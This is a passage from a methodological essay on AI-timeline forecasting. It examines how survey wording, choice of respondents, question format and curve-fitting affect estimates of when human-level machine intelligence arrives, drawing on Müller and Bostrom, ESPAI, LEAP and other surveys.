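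These figures apply only to disruptions that end progress for good. If a recession or a pause delays research by five years, the dates move by up to five years and the eventual chance of HLMI stays the same.

### When AI causes the disruption

The calculation also assumes that the risk of disruption is independent of progress in AI. That is false if AI causes the disruption, which Chalmers said he could not exclude. Many forecasters expect AI to do serious harm on a smaller scale. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gave a 62% chance that, by the end of 2050, AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%. An event of that size would be far too small to end progress, but it could lead governments to restrict AI. It is also more likely if AI advances quickly,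 which is when HLMI would otherwise come early.

Another invented example shows how this affects the answers. Imagine 100 equally likely futures. In 50 of them, the technology develops fast enough to produce HLMI by 2040 if nothing interferes, but in 20 of those 50, an AI just short of human level causes a disaster that ends progress first. In the other 50, the technology develops too slowly to produce HLMI by 2040, and no disaster happens before then. HLMI therefore arrives by 2040 in 30 of the 100 futures, so its unconditional probability is 30%. To find the conditional probability, we discard the 20 futures with disasters, which leaves 30 out of 80, or 37.5%.

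A respondent told to "assume no catastrophe" may well answer 50% instead. They keep the 20 disastrous futures and repair them by imagining how long the technology would take without interruption. Discarding and repairing give the same answer when disruptions are independent of AI, but not here. Converting the 50% to an unconditional probability requires multiplying it by 60%, the chance of avoiding disaster in the fast futures. Multiplying it by 80%, the share of all futures in which progress survives, gives 40%, which is too high. Neither Müller and Bostrom's instruction nor ESPAI's specifies whether to discard the disrupted futures or repair them.

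### Putting numbers on derailment

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* (2023), Ted Sanders and Ari Allyn-Feuer tried to estimate the probability of disruptions as well as of technical progress. They defined transformative AGI, roughly, as AI that can do nearly any human task for less than $25 an hour. They estimated probabilities for ten steps, each assuming that the earlier steps had succeeded.

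| Step needed by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Invent the algorithms | 60% |
| Find a fast enough way to train the AI | 40% |
| Cut running costs below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Produce cheap, capable robots at scale | 60% |
| Massively expand production of chips and power | 46% |
| Avoid derailment by regulation | 70% |
| Avoid derailment by delays that AI causes | 90% |
| Avoid derailment by war | 70% |
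| Avoid derailment by pandemic | 90% |
| Avoid derailment by severe depression | 95% |

The first five probabilities multiply to about 1.1% and the last five to about 38%, which makes the final estimate 0.4%. The result is low mostly because of the technology and manufacturing probabilities, since removing every derailment would raise the estimate only to 1.1%.

A 62% chance of derailment over twenty years averages nearly 5% a year, about ten times the rate in the Carrier example. But Sanders and Allyn-Feuer counted anything that would delay transformative AGI past 2043, including a war from which research recovered by 2050. Disruptions that permanently end progress must therefore be much rarer.

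Their estimates also show how much the wording of a survey's condition could matter. Suppose two respondents accept all five derailment figures and think that the technology has a 50% chance of being ready by 2043 if nothing interferes, but interpret the condition differently. One takes it to exclude all five kinds of derailment and answers 50%. The other takes it to exclude only war and pandemics, and so still has to account for regulation, AI-caused delay and depression. The chance of avoiding all three is 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 60%, so the second respondent answers about 30%.

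Readers disputed the 62% when the paper appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum. One pointed out that if the first five steps had only a 1% chance of success by 2043, any success would probably come just before the deadline, leaving little time for a later derailment. Sanders answered that the derailments would come earlier. He explained that the calculation starts with the chance of success if nothing derails progress, then applies the chance of derailment in a world otherwise on track. This method is correct for the fast futures in the example above, but it requires people to picture the on-track world accurately. The critic thought a 30% chance of derailment by war was reasonable while chipmaking remained concentrated in Taiwan, but too high for a world already expanding production massively. Sanders agreed that the figure might be based too closely on present conditions.

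Another commenter doubted that a depression would matter much, because past financial crises had not visibly slowed scientific publishing, patenting or the growth of AI models. If so, respondents can mostly ignore whether the condition covers recessions.

A more general objection is to multiplying so many estimates. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave each a 50% chance, and arrived at about 2%. After Trump had passed four, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave 74%. Yudkowsky used this case in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* to describe three common errors. People don't revise their estimates for later stages enough when they imagine that the earlier ones have succeeded. They overlook routes that bypass a stage. They also prefer middling probabilities,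 and multiplying enough of them can make almost anything look unlikely.

The arithmetic is sound, because P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A) for any two events. Yudkowsky had also criticised Jeff Kaufman's estimate for cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of later revival. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that it would take many more examples to show whether the method helps or hurts. He noted that people commonly use it, with fairly good results, to estimate how many potential customers will complete each step towards a purchase. A former participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that its best forecasters used the method all the time.

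Sanders and Allyn-Feuer knew of the objection and did use conditional estimates. Sanders said their 46% for chips and power would have been much lower if they had not assumed that the earlier steps had succeeded. The harder question is whether all the steps are necessary. In a comment on *Transformative AGI by 2043*, one reader compared the estimate to giving the sum of five random quantities a 1/2⁵ chance of exceeding its average, on the grounds that each quantity must exceed its own average. But a high value for one can make up for a low value for another, as very efficient algorithms could make up for expensive chips. The reader later acknowledged that the running-cost step did allow for such algorithms, but still wondered what the separate steps for algorithms and training were meant to measure.

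The reader who had challenged the 62% also noticed that the calculation gave no chance to worlds that start off track and then catch up. An economic boom, for instance, might speed up AI as much as a depression would slow it. With three such possibilities at 5% each, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95³, or 14%, and

0.01 × 0.38 + 0.99 × 0.14 ≈ 0.14.

This is more than thirty times the original estimate. The 5% figures are arbitrary, but even at 1% each, the result would be about 3%. The reader conceded that a world decades behind schedule would be hard to rescue. Still, when nearly all the probability lies in off-track worlds, a small chance of catching up matters more than the precise risk of war.

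### Assuming that AGI does arrive

In LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists for the chance that AGI would arrive before 2100, and then for the year in which they expected it, assuming that it does arrive. Unlike the other surveys, LEAP did not include an instruction to assume that no catastrophe would occur, so a panelist who fears a nuclear war can lower the first answer.

The experts' median estimates were an 80% chance that AGI arrives at all and, assuming it does, a median arrival year of 2050. Together these imply a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (0.80 × 0.50), not 50%. The chance reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because multiplying the two group medians may not give the same result as multiplying each expert's own two probabilities and then taking the median.

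Placing LEAP's 2050 beside a no-disruption median would hide large disagreements. Suppose someone thinks AGI is probably impossible and gives it a 10% chance this century, but expects it around 2050 if it comes at all. They would answer 2050 to LEAP's question. Under a no-disruption condition, their 50% year would be after 2100 or "never", because they would still think AGI is probably impossible. Someone else might be sure that the technology will be ready around 2050 but fear that a war will come first. That person could answer 2050 to both questions.

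Readers can compare the two kinds of answer by converting each to an unconditional probability for the same year. Carrier's figures imply 60% by 2050 if nothing disrupts progress, or about 55% with the illustrative 0.5% yearly risk of disruption. The LEAP figure is 40%, for a different milestone. The LEAP panelists supplied both numbers needed for their conversion, but Carrier's conversion requires a disruption rate that nobody asked him to estimate.

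## Choosing whom to ask: philosophers and other academics compared with AI researchers

The LessWrong reader who proposed discounting Carrier because he is a historian assumed that people in some other field would do better. There is little evidence either way, because 80% of the surveys on record went to researchers in AI or AGI, according to AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts*. Two early surveys also included a few philosophers.

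### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom invited 549 people from four groups. The first was the 88 participants in a 2011 conference in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI (PT-AI), which Müller had organised. Most were interested in theory and did no technical work, and many were critical of claims that AI would progress easily. The second group, 111 people who attended two AGI conferences in Oxford in December 2012, were mostly technical researchers and wanted the field to return to building general intelligence. Müller and Bostrom also invited members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which admits only published researchers, and the 100 most-cited living authors in AI, who were older and more senior than the average academic.

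| Group | Answered | 10% year | 50% year | 90% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI conference | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| Most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The years are medians and leave out anyone who answered "never". The PT-AI participants had a reputation for scepticism, yet their 50% year is two years earlier than that of the most-cited AI researchers. The AGI attendees differed most from the other groups. They gave a median 90% chance that machines far better than people would follow within thirty years of HLMI, compared with 50% to 60% in the other groups.

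Only the AGI attendees had a median as early as 2040, the year people usually quote from this survey. They made up 20% of the people invited but gave 42% of the answers. They had heard about the questionnaire at their conference and received it about ten days later, whereas the PT-AI participants received theirs more than a year after their meeting. Without the AGI attendees, the overall 10% year would hardly have changed, but the 50% year would have been between 2048 and 2050, because the median of pooled groups can't fall outside the range of their separate medians.

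AI Impacts' secondary summary, *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*, lists the most-cited authors' medians as 2022/2040/2075, but those are the figures for all respondents combined. It also gives the PT-AI response rate as 43%, but 43 is the number of people who answered. Someone relying on that table would think the field's leading researchers had independently arrived at 2040, when their median in the original paper is 2050.

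Müller and Bostrom published no medians by discipline, so their survey doesn't show what philosophers thought. Respondents named their home discipline, and 20 of the 170 answers came from philosophy, against 107 from computer science and 14 from psychology or cognitive science. A historian like Carrier would have been among the nine in "other academic discipline". The PT-AI figures are the nearest substitute, but a poor one. AI Impacts describes that conference, judging by its list of speakers, as a fairly even mixture of philosophers, computer scientists and others. Even if all 20 philosophers had attended, they would have supplied fewer than half of its 43 answers. The number of philosophers may also be slightly below 20, since Müller and Bostrom counted anyone who belonged to two groups once in each.

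### Six philosophers in Oxford

Sandberg and Bostrom surveyed attendees at a 2011 conference in Oxford, and 35 of them, about 41%, responded. The median estimates for when human-level machine intelligence would arrive were 2028 for a 10% chance, 2050 for a 50% chance and 2150 for a 90% chance. The middle half of the answers for the 50% year ran from 2040 to 2080. Six respondents worked in philosophy, eight in AI and robotics, and eight in computer science and engineering. The rest worked in business or in other fields ranging from neuroscience to literature.

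Sandberg and Bostrom found no significant differences between fields in who respondents thought would build the machine, what its consequences would be, or how closely it would resemble a brain. They did not list arrival dates among the comparisons, but they concluded more generally that people's views "did not link strongly to their formal background".

With only six philosophers, the comparison could hardly have found a statistically significant difference. If five of the six had put their 50% year after 2050, and only three of the eight AI researchers had, the gap would be 83% against 38%, which would be worth knowing about. Yet if field made no difference, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in seven, and researchers usually call a difference significant only if chance would produce it less than one time in twenty.

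Six answers are also too few to fix the philosophers' own median. If we draw six people at random from a large group, the chance that all of them fall on the same side of the group's median is

2 × (1/2)⁶ ≈ 3%.

The range from the earliest of the six answers to the latest has a 97% chance of containing the true median, compared with 78% for the narrower range from the second answer to the fifth. At a conference where the middle half of the answers covered forty years, either range would probably be decades wide.

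The six had chosen to attend a conference on machine intelligence, so they were not a random sample of philosophers either. On average, respondents there said they had already given these issues nearly sustained study.

The form did include one question that could be checked a month later, when IBM's computer Watson was due to play two human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. The philosophers were the most sceptical group, giving Watson a median 50% chance of winning, and the general academics and business people were the least sceptical, with 70%. Watson won, but this is only weak evidence against the philosophers' judgment, because an event with a 50% chance happens half the time and the differences between the groups were again not significant.

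### Public predictions by field

Public statements about AI show far larger differences between fields. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a cleaned version of a collection of these statements that MIRI commissioned. AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey results and statements that weren't about general AI, and added a few missing statements. These changes reduced the collection from 95 predictions to 65. AI Impacts also sorted the predictors by the kind of work they appeared to do, and recorded the earliest year by which each statement implied that human-level AI was more likely than not. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* gives the medians for statements made since 2000.

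| Predictors | Predictions since 2000 | Median year |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Futurists | 6 | 2031 |
| Others | 6 | 2101 |

The 18-year gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers fits Müller and Bostrom's results, where the gap was ten years. The median of 2101 for everyone else is weak evidence that outsiders expect a much longer wait, because it is the midpoint between the third and fourth of only six predictions. AI Impacts uses 2062 for the same category when comparing it with a survey of similar people, and doesn't explain the difference.

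The coding can also make a prediction look later than the speaker meant. If somebody said only that AI would obviously exist before the year 3000, the dataset would record 3000. Publication bias, by contrast, makes the dates earlier. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* imagines ten people writing books about the year 2050, each expecting AI in a different decade of the century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, and the others will have no reason to. Perhaps for this reason, median survey dates have tended to be about a decade later than those from public statements by comparable people.

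### The misread column

The same collection had once led Armstrong and Sotala (2012) to conclude that expertise did not help in predicting dates. Their paper, *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, compared 62 predictions by experts with 33 by non-experts. Of the experts' predictions, 34% put AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 39% of the non-experts', and the graphs for the two groups looked almost identical.

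In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016), Katja Grace traced this result to a misread spreadsheet. The published data did not record whether each predictor was an expert, but it had columns for how the person had reached the date, including one headed "expert authority". Exactly 62 predictions carried that label and 33 did not. The label seems to have meant either that an expert had relied on intuition without giving reasons, or that a layperson had relied on experts.

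An AI researcher who offered an argument could therefore count as a non-expert, as Ben Goertzel and Marcus Hutter did, while the journalist Brad Darrach counted as an expert. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and three other people were in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made the mistake.

Grace found only about ten of the 95 entries obviously misclassified, and she didn't have time to reclassify everyone and rerun the comparison, so she didn't show that experts and non-experts differ. Armstrong then recounted the predictions using AI Impacts' four categories. 54% of AGI researchers' predictions and 47% of futurists' put AI 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else. Half of the last group's predictions were more than 75 years ahead.

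This recount suggests that field does matter, but the percentages fit groups of only 13, 15, 22 and 8 predictions, so the 13% is probably one prediction out of eight. Individual dates in the collection can also be flimsy. Armstrong predicted in a 2007 manuscript that AI would arrive in 2207. He counted this as a non-expert prediction in the original analysis and admitted in *AI timeline prediction data* that he no longer stood by it.

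### People who refuse and people who join

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had criticised AI since before his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*, gave a keynote speech at PT-AI in 2011. When Müller and Bostrom sent him their questionnaire, he refused to fill it in and called it biased and "a waste of time". They had tried to prevent such refusals by asking people to respond "even (or especially) if you think this exercise is futile or misguided". Someone who rejects the premise of a question still has little reason to give three dates, so the medians may be too early, as with Kruel's interviews.

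To test whether non-respondents expected a later arrival, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 of them at random, 11 from PT-AI and 17 from the most-cited authors, and urged them by personal e-mail to respond. Three did. The one from PT-AI gave a date for a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence that was decades later than that group's median, and the two from the most-cited group gave dates about 25 years earlier than their group's median. Müller and Bostrom found no support for the idea that non-respondents expected a later arrival, but warned that the sample was very small.

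The follow-up sample of three was too small to offer much reassurance. Even if 70% of the non-respondents expected HLMI later than their group's median, a sample of three would include two or more early answers more than one time in five. The 25 people who ignored a personal plea are also the ones most likely to resemble Dreyfus. At PT-AI, 45 of the 88 participants had not answered the original survey. If all 45 would have said "never", the median answer for the whole conference would have been "never". That is unlikely, but the data can't rule it out.

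Selection also happens much earlier, when people choose a career. AI Impacts argues that people who expect rapid progress in AI are more likely to enter the field, and that those who think human-level AI is close are more likely to work on AGI. Researchers would then give earlier dates than equally well-informed people who had never faced that choice. AI Impacts estimates that this could account for up to two decades of the difference between the estimates of AGI researchers and other AI researchers, and for several decades more between AI researchers and the public. It calls these upper limits, since the gaps might exist simply because researchers know more. A survey could separate the two explanations by asking students for their dates before they specialise and again some years later. If the future AI researchers were already more optimistic at the start, their training didn't cause that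 optimism.

In Müller and Bostrom's results, the career effect appears only in the AGI group. If optimism drew people into AI as a whole, the theorists at PT-AI should have given later dates than the most-cited AI researchers, but their 50% year was slightly earlier. However, the PT-AI group was also self-selected, since philosophers uninterested in AI would not have attended the conference in Thessaloniki. Outsiders who agree to estimate a date for HLMI, including Carrier, are rarely far removed from the field.

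### Neuroscientists on copying a brain

One way around this problem is to recruit people without telling them what they will predict. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists in late 2024. Some had published on how the brain physically stores memories, and the rest had presented work at a large computational neuroscience conference. The invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory and offered the memory specialists $75 and the others $20. Even so, only 12.1% of the specialists and 7.3% of the others responded, but the invitation did not warn off people who disliked speculation about AI.

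The survey ended by asking about whole brain emulation, a digital copy of a particular brain that reproduces its internal workings so closely that its behaviour is indistinguishable from the original's. For each of three species, respondents gave the years by which they put the chance of emulation at 10%, 50% and 90%.

| Species | 10% year | 50% year | 90% year |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* (a roundworm) | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
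| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The years are approximate because respondents had to round to the nearest date on a list. The list went from 2095 to 2125 and then to 2150, so an answer of 2125 could mean anything from about 2110 to 2137.

The neuroscientists' date of 2125 is for human emulation and Müller and Bostrom's 2040 is for HLMI, so the two dates don't show that neuroscientists expect HLMI 85 years later than AI researchers do. A fast enough emulation of a capable person could do that person's mental work and would qualify as HLMI under the easier definitions, but HLMI doesn't have to be an emulation. By the rule for harder and easier milestones, a neuroscientist who gives human emulation a 50% chance by 2125 should give HLMI *at least* a 50% chance by then, and could consistently expect it in 2030.

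The neuroscientists' dates matter more to people who think copying the brain is the most likely route to HLMI. Among Müller and Bostrom's groups, those people were concentrated in the AGI attendees, 46% of whom included whole brain emulation when asked which approaches might contribute most. None of the most-cited AI authors included it.

Among the neuroscientists, memory specialists gave a median 30% chance that someone could in theory decode at least some long-term memories from a perfectly preserved brain, compared with 50% for the others. There were so few specialists that this difference was not statistically significant. Respondents' own estimates also closely tracked their guesses about what other participants would say, so many probably overestimated how much their colleagues agreed with them.

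### Philosophers and others on digital minds

In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025 about the arrival of digital minds, a milestone that philosophers have studied more than engineers have. They defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and told respondents to count only those that could be benefited or harmed at least about as much as a typical human. Respondents gave median chances of 20% that such a mind would exist by 2030, 40% by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100.

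For 2040, Caviola and Saad also reported medians by field and asked respondents to guess the median of their own group.

| Group | People | Median chance by 2040 | Average guess of own group's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital minds researchers | 18 | 50.5% | 42% |
| AI research and policy | 18 | 50% | 32% |
| Philosophy, cognitive and social science | 20 | 35% | 33% |
| Professional forecasters | 7 | 15% | 30% |
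| No specific expertise | 4 | 31.5% | 32% |

This is the most direct recent comparison between AI specialists and philosophers, although the third group mixes philosophers with other academics. The AI specialists were more confident by 15 percentage points, but this doesn't mean they expect faster technical progress. A philosopher might expect machines to do all human work by 2035 and still give a low figure here because they doubt that a computer can have experiences. HLMI and digital minds could arrive in either order, or one without the other. Respondents gave a median chance of 27.5% that digital minds would come before AGI, and some explained that economically valuable work doesn't require experience.

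Caviola and Saad did not ask respondents to assume that no catastrophe would occur, and in their comments respondents mentioned a catastrophe happening first far more often than any other obstacle. The resulting estimates are therefore closer to unconditional probabilities than to the estimates in Müller and Bostrom's survey, which were conditional on there being no catastrophe.

Caviola and Saad recruited partly through groups that study digital minds, and they warn that their sample probably contains too many people who find the subject plausible and important. The guesses in the last column are consistent with this, since AI specialists expected their group to say 32% and it said 50%. They may have been thinking of their typical colleagues, who were less confident than the people who agreed to take part. Caviola and Saad also suggest that professional pressure may stop people from voicing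 short timelines, so that each person thinks their own view is rarer than it is.

### Weighing insiders against outsiders

AI researchers are an obvious group to ask because they know what current systems fail at and which obstacles have recently been overcome. They also have some track record on shorter-term forecasts. In an early scoring of the 2016 ESPAI forecasts for particular tasks, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* found that researchers had been too early on six milestones and too late on six, which is about the even split that good median estimates should produce.

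It is less clear that this skill carries over to HLMI. In a part of their argument that doesn't depend on the spreadsheet, Armstrong and Sotala drew on psychological research to argue that experts do best on repeated tasks where they soon learn whether they were right. Someone who forecasts a dozen narrow milestones gets some feedback within a few years, but HLMI will happen at most once, and the people who estimated its date in 2012 have mostly had no feedback that would improve their next estimate. Müller and Bostrom's respondents seem to have sensed this, because on a scale from 0 to 9 they rated their expertise at an average of 6.3 for technical AI work and 5.9 for the survey's own questions.

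The best argument for asking people outside AI research is that much of the disagreement concerns questions outside machine learning. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) found that the two sides of the dispute over whether AGI will transform society differed over whether intelligence can exist outside biology, what time frame suits a technological prediction, and what path technology follows in the long run. Training language models gives a researcher no special authority on these questions, which philosophers, neuroscientists and historians of technology have at least studied. Fisher and Severini argue for a broader idea of who counts as an expert.

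Studying a relevant question isn't enough to enable someone to predict when an invention will arrive, and none of these surveys shows that philosophers or historians can do so. Armstrong and Sotala say that historians, among others, will generally be no more accurate about AI than anyone else, however distinguished they are in their own field. They recommend judging a non-expert's prediction as if we didn't know who had made it. Demski's prediction of 2027 does better by this standard than Carrier's of 2040, because only Demski gave reasons.

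Philosophers and other academics may also be repeating AI researchers' estimates. Several of Caviola and Saad's respondents said they had relied on forecasts of AI progress, and one cited the 2022 ESPAI results. If a philosopher takes a date from a survey of AI researchers, including that philosopher in the next survey counts the researchers' opinion twice. Surveyors could detect this by asking respondents which forecasts they had seen.

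The choice of respondents probably matters less than the wording of the question, at least among people willing to answer. The 50% year differs by at most ten years between Müller and Bostrom's groups, but by 69 years between the "every task" and "any occupation" questions in the 2023 ESPAI. Surveyors who question several fields would learn more by asking each about what its members know. AI researchers could estimate when machines will manage particular tasks, neuroscientists how much of the brain's detail a machine would need to copy, and historians how long comparable inventions took to go from a working demonstration to general use. Surveyors should require reasons from all of them, since readers can check those whatever the field.

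## Asking for years or for probabilities, and combining the answers

Kruel asked Carrier a fixed-probability question, giving him three probabilities and asking for the year for each. In a fixed-year question, he would have named three years and asked for the chance of HLMI by each. Someone with settled beliefs would give matching answers to both, because the answers are points on the same cumulative curve.

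In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, their report on the first ESPAI, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) found that whether they asked for years or for probabilities affected the answers to every timing question.

### Seventeen years or thirty-four

In the 2023 ESPAI, Grace and colleagues randomly assigned each respondent to give either years or probabilities throughout the survey. For HLMI, 875 people gave the years by which they expected a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of it arriving, and 837 gave the probability of it arriving within 10, 20 and 40 years. The 50% point was 17 years away for the group asked for years and 34 years away for the group asked for probabilities. Because the assignment was random, differences between the people in each group are very unlikely to explain a gap this large.

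*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) gives the median answers before any curve fitting, and they show the same doubling.

| Form of question | Wait for a 10% chance of HLMI | Wait for a 50% chance of HLMI |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-probability | 5 years | 20 years |
| Fixed-year | 10 years | 40 years |

The survey's well-known date of 2047 comes from averaging both groups' curves. Separately, the groups' dates were 2040 and 2057.

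Earlier surveys found a smaller effect in the same direction. In a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers, the fixed-probability form made waits 43% shorter. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), which reported the survey, mistakenly gives the reduction as 57%. Its coefficient of −0.570 comes from a regression on the logarithm of the wait, and e^−0.57 is about 0.57, so the waits were 57% as long. The same conversion for the 2016 survey gives waits 29% shorter. The effect may not extend to every question about AI. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) used both forms to ask AI researchers and the American public when an AI would have experiences, and found no significant difference in the median forecasts.

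Nobody has established why fixed-probability questions produce earlier dates. Overconfidence is an obvious possible explanation, but it doesn't seem to fit the ESPAI results. People asked for a range that covers a stated probability tend to make it too narrow, as *The samplr package*, a paper on modelling human judgment, points out. Such a range should start too late and end too early, but in ESPAI the fixed-probability answers were earlier by the same factor at both 10% and 50%.

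Anchoring, the habit of staying too close to the first number considered, fits the answers better. Someone who begins with the year for a 10% chance starts from a near date and may not move far enough from it for the 50% year, which makes the curve too early. Someone who begins with the chance of HLMI within ten years starts from a small probability and may not raise it enough for later years, which makes the curve too late. Surveyors could test this by asking first for the year for a 90% chance, or for the chance within forty years.

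Some fixed-year respondents also seem to have misread the question. Grace and colleagues discarded 555 answers to timing questions because the probabilities fell over time, which is impossible for the chance of arrival *by* a given year. These respondents may have been giving a separate chance for each period. If someone means 20% in the first ten years, 30% in the next ten and 50% in the twenty after that, their true 50% point is 20 years away, but an analyst who reads the figures as cumulative will put it at 40. Such an answer looks valid because the numbers rise. Grace and colleagues removed answers that summed to 100% only if the same person had given falling probabilities elsewhere, so some misreadings probably survived. They would have to be very common to double the median on their own.

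### Which form to trust

Laboratory experiments slightly favor asking for probabilities, but their results conflict. Abbas, Budescu and colleagues (2008), in *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods*, found a "slight but consistent superiority" for naming a value and asking for its probability. This method gave more accurate and more consistent answers, took a little less time, and was preferred by most participants. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes two other experiments with opposite results and concludes that neither approach has proved better. Experimenters can measure accuracy only for quantities whose true values they can find out, so their results may not carry over to an invention decades away.

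A clear advantage of the fixed-year form is that people who doubt HLMI will ever arrive can give low probabilities for every year, whereas a fixed-probability question pushes them to name a date. This is a reason to lean towards the later answers, but only slightly, given the risk of misreading. Grace and colleagues treat the gap between the two sets of answers as evidence against the accuracy of both. They cite an extreme case from another study, where college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how researchers asked.

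Carrier, Kruel's other interviewees, attendees at the 2011 Oxford conference and Müller and Bostrom's respondents all answered fixed-probability questions, so the ESPAI figure comparable to their dates is 2040, not 2047. If HLMI arrived early, that wouldn't show that the fixed-probability form is better. If researchers in general underestimated progress, whichever form produced earlier dates would score better, even if it were worse at measuring what people believe.

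### Fitting a curve to Carrier's answer

Carrier gave no probability for 2026. To estimate one, an analyst chooses a family of curves and finds the member that passes closest to the three points he did give. ESPAI's analysts use the gamma distribution, which starts at zero and has a long tail towards late dates. It has two adjustable numbers: the shape, and the scale, which stretches the curve in time. For Carrier, the steps are:

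1. Turn the years into waits. Counted from the end of 2011, 2020, 2040 and 2080 are 9, 29 and 69 years away.
2. Write down the curve. With a shape of 2 and a scale of s years, the chance of arrival within t years is F(t) = 1 − (1 + t/s) × e^(−t/s).
3. Choose s to make the errors small. The usual method, least squares, minimises (F(9) − 0.10)² + (F(29) − 0.50)² + (F(69) − 0.90)². A scale of about 17.3 years works well.
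4. Check the fit. The curve reaches 10%, 50% and 90% after about 9, 29 and 67 years, so only the last point is noticeably off, by two years.
5. Read off the new date. The end of 2026 is 15 years away, and 15/17.3 is 0.867, so F(15) = 1 − 1.867 × e^(−0.867), or about 22%.

The 22% figure comes from a gamma curve fitted to Carrier's answers, not from Carrier himself. He gave 2020 as his 10% year and 2040 as his 50% year, which requires only that his probability of arrival by 2026 lie between 10% and 50%. A straight line between those two points also gives 22%, so the choice of a gamma curve makes little difference here. But someone who expected nothing until a burst of progress in the late 2030s could have given the same three years as Carrier and put only 11% on arrival by 2026.

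The curve also implies beliefs that Carrier may not have held. It makes 2029 the most likely year of arrival and gives a mean date of 2046. It leaves about 4% for dates after 2100 and nothing for "never", because every gamma curve eventually reaches 100%. A shape of 2 also implies a model that Carrier did not propose, in which HLMI arrives after two breakthroughs, one following the other, each with the same chance of arriving each year until it does and each taking 17.3 years on average.

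A gamma curve happens to fit Carrier's answer. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can match any two of a respondent's points but not always the third. Adamczewski found that when the fit was bad, least squares tended to match two points and miss the third. One respondent had put a 90% chance on arrival within 150 years, and the fitted curve made it 99.98%. In least squares this counts as a small error of ten percentage points, but it cuts the chance of a wait of more than 150 years from one in ten to one in five thousand.

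### Combining many answers

The dates quoted so far from Müller and Bostrom are medians of the stated years. They also published the means, which are much later.

| Group | Median 50% year | Mean 50% year |
|---|---|---|
| PT-AI conference | 2048 | 2092 |
| AGI conferences | 2040 | 2073 |
| Greek AI association | 2050 | 2097 |
| Most-cited AI authors | 2050 | 2072 |
| All | 2040 | 2081 |

The means are later because nobody could choose a year before 2012, while the menu ran to 5000. A few late answers are enough to produce the 44-year gap in the PT-AI group. If 39 of its 43 respondents had averaged 2048 and the other four had said 2500, the mean would have been

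(39 × 2048 + 4 × 2500) / 43 = 2090.

The choice between median and mean changes which group looks more sceptical. The theorists at PT-AI expected HLMI two years earlier than the most-cited AI authors by the median, but twenty years later by the mean. The median better describes the typical member of each group, while the mean shows that more of the theorists expected a very long wait, or that some expected an even longer one. The median is safer for a single date, because the mean depends on whether someone who expects a very long wait writes 2300 or 4000.

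Grace and colleagues avoid this problem in ESPAI by averaging probabilities instead of years. They fit a gamma curve to each person's answers, then take the mean of all the curves at each year t:

F_group(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n.

The group's 50% date is the year in which this average reaches 0.5. A person who expects HLMI in 2300 and a person who expects it in 4000 both add roughly zero to the average for 2050. In a group of a thousand, one person's answer can move the average for any year by at most a tenth of a percentage point.

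An analyst can also take the median of the curves at each year. Suppose five people give chances of 1%, 2%, 5%, 40% and 90% for 2040. Their mean is about 28% and their median is 5%. A few enthusiasts raise the mean for early years, and a few doubters lower it for late years, so the mean curve rises more gradually than the median curve. Adamczewski found this pattern for HLMI, FAOL and all four jobs in the survey. Zhang and colleagues instead took the median shape and the median scale of everyone's curves. This also gave a steeper curve than averaging probabilities did, but hardly changed the 50% date of 2060.

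Averaging probabilities also has a weakness, because it nearly ignores how confident the doubters are. Adamczewski gives the example of two people who say 1% and 10%, which average to 5.5%. If the first person says 0.1% instead, the average falls only to 5.05%, although that person now thinks the event is ten times less likely. With a geometric average of the odds, the same change would lower the result from 3.2% to 1.0%. He couldn't use that method for ESPAI, because many respondents gave 0% or 100%, and a single 0% can pull the group's result down to zero.

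### What to do with "never"

Müller and Bostrom's form had a box marked "never" beside each probability. Of the 170 respondents, two ticked it for the 10% year, seven (4.1%) for the 50% year and 28 (16.5%) for the 90% year. The published averages leave these answers out, so the median of 2075 for a 90% chance covers only respondents who thought the probability would ever reach 90%.

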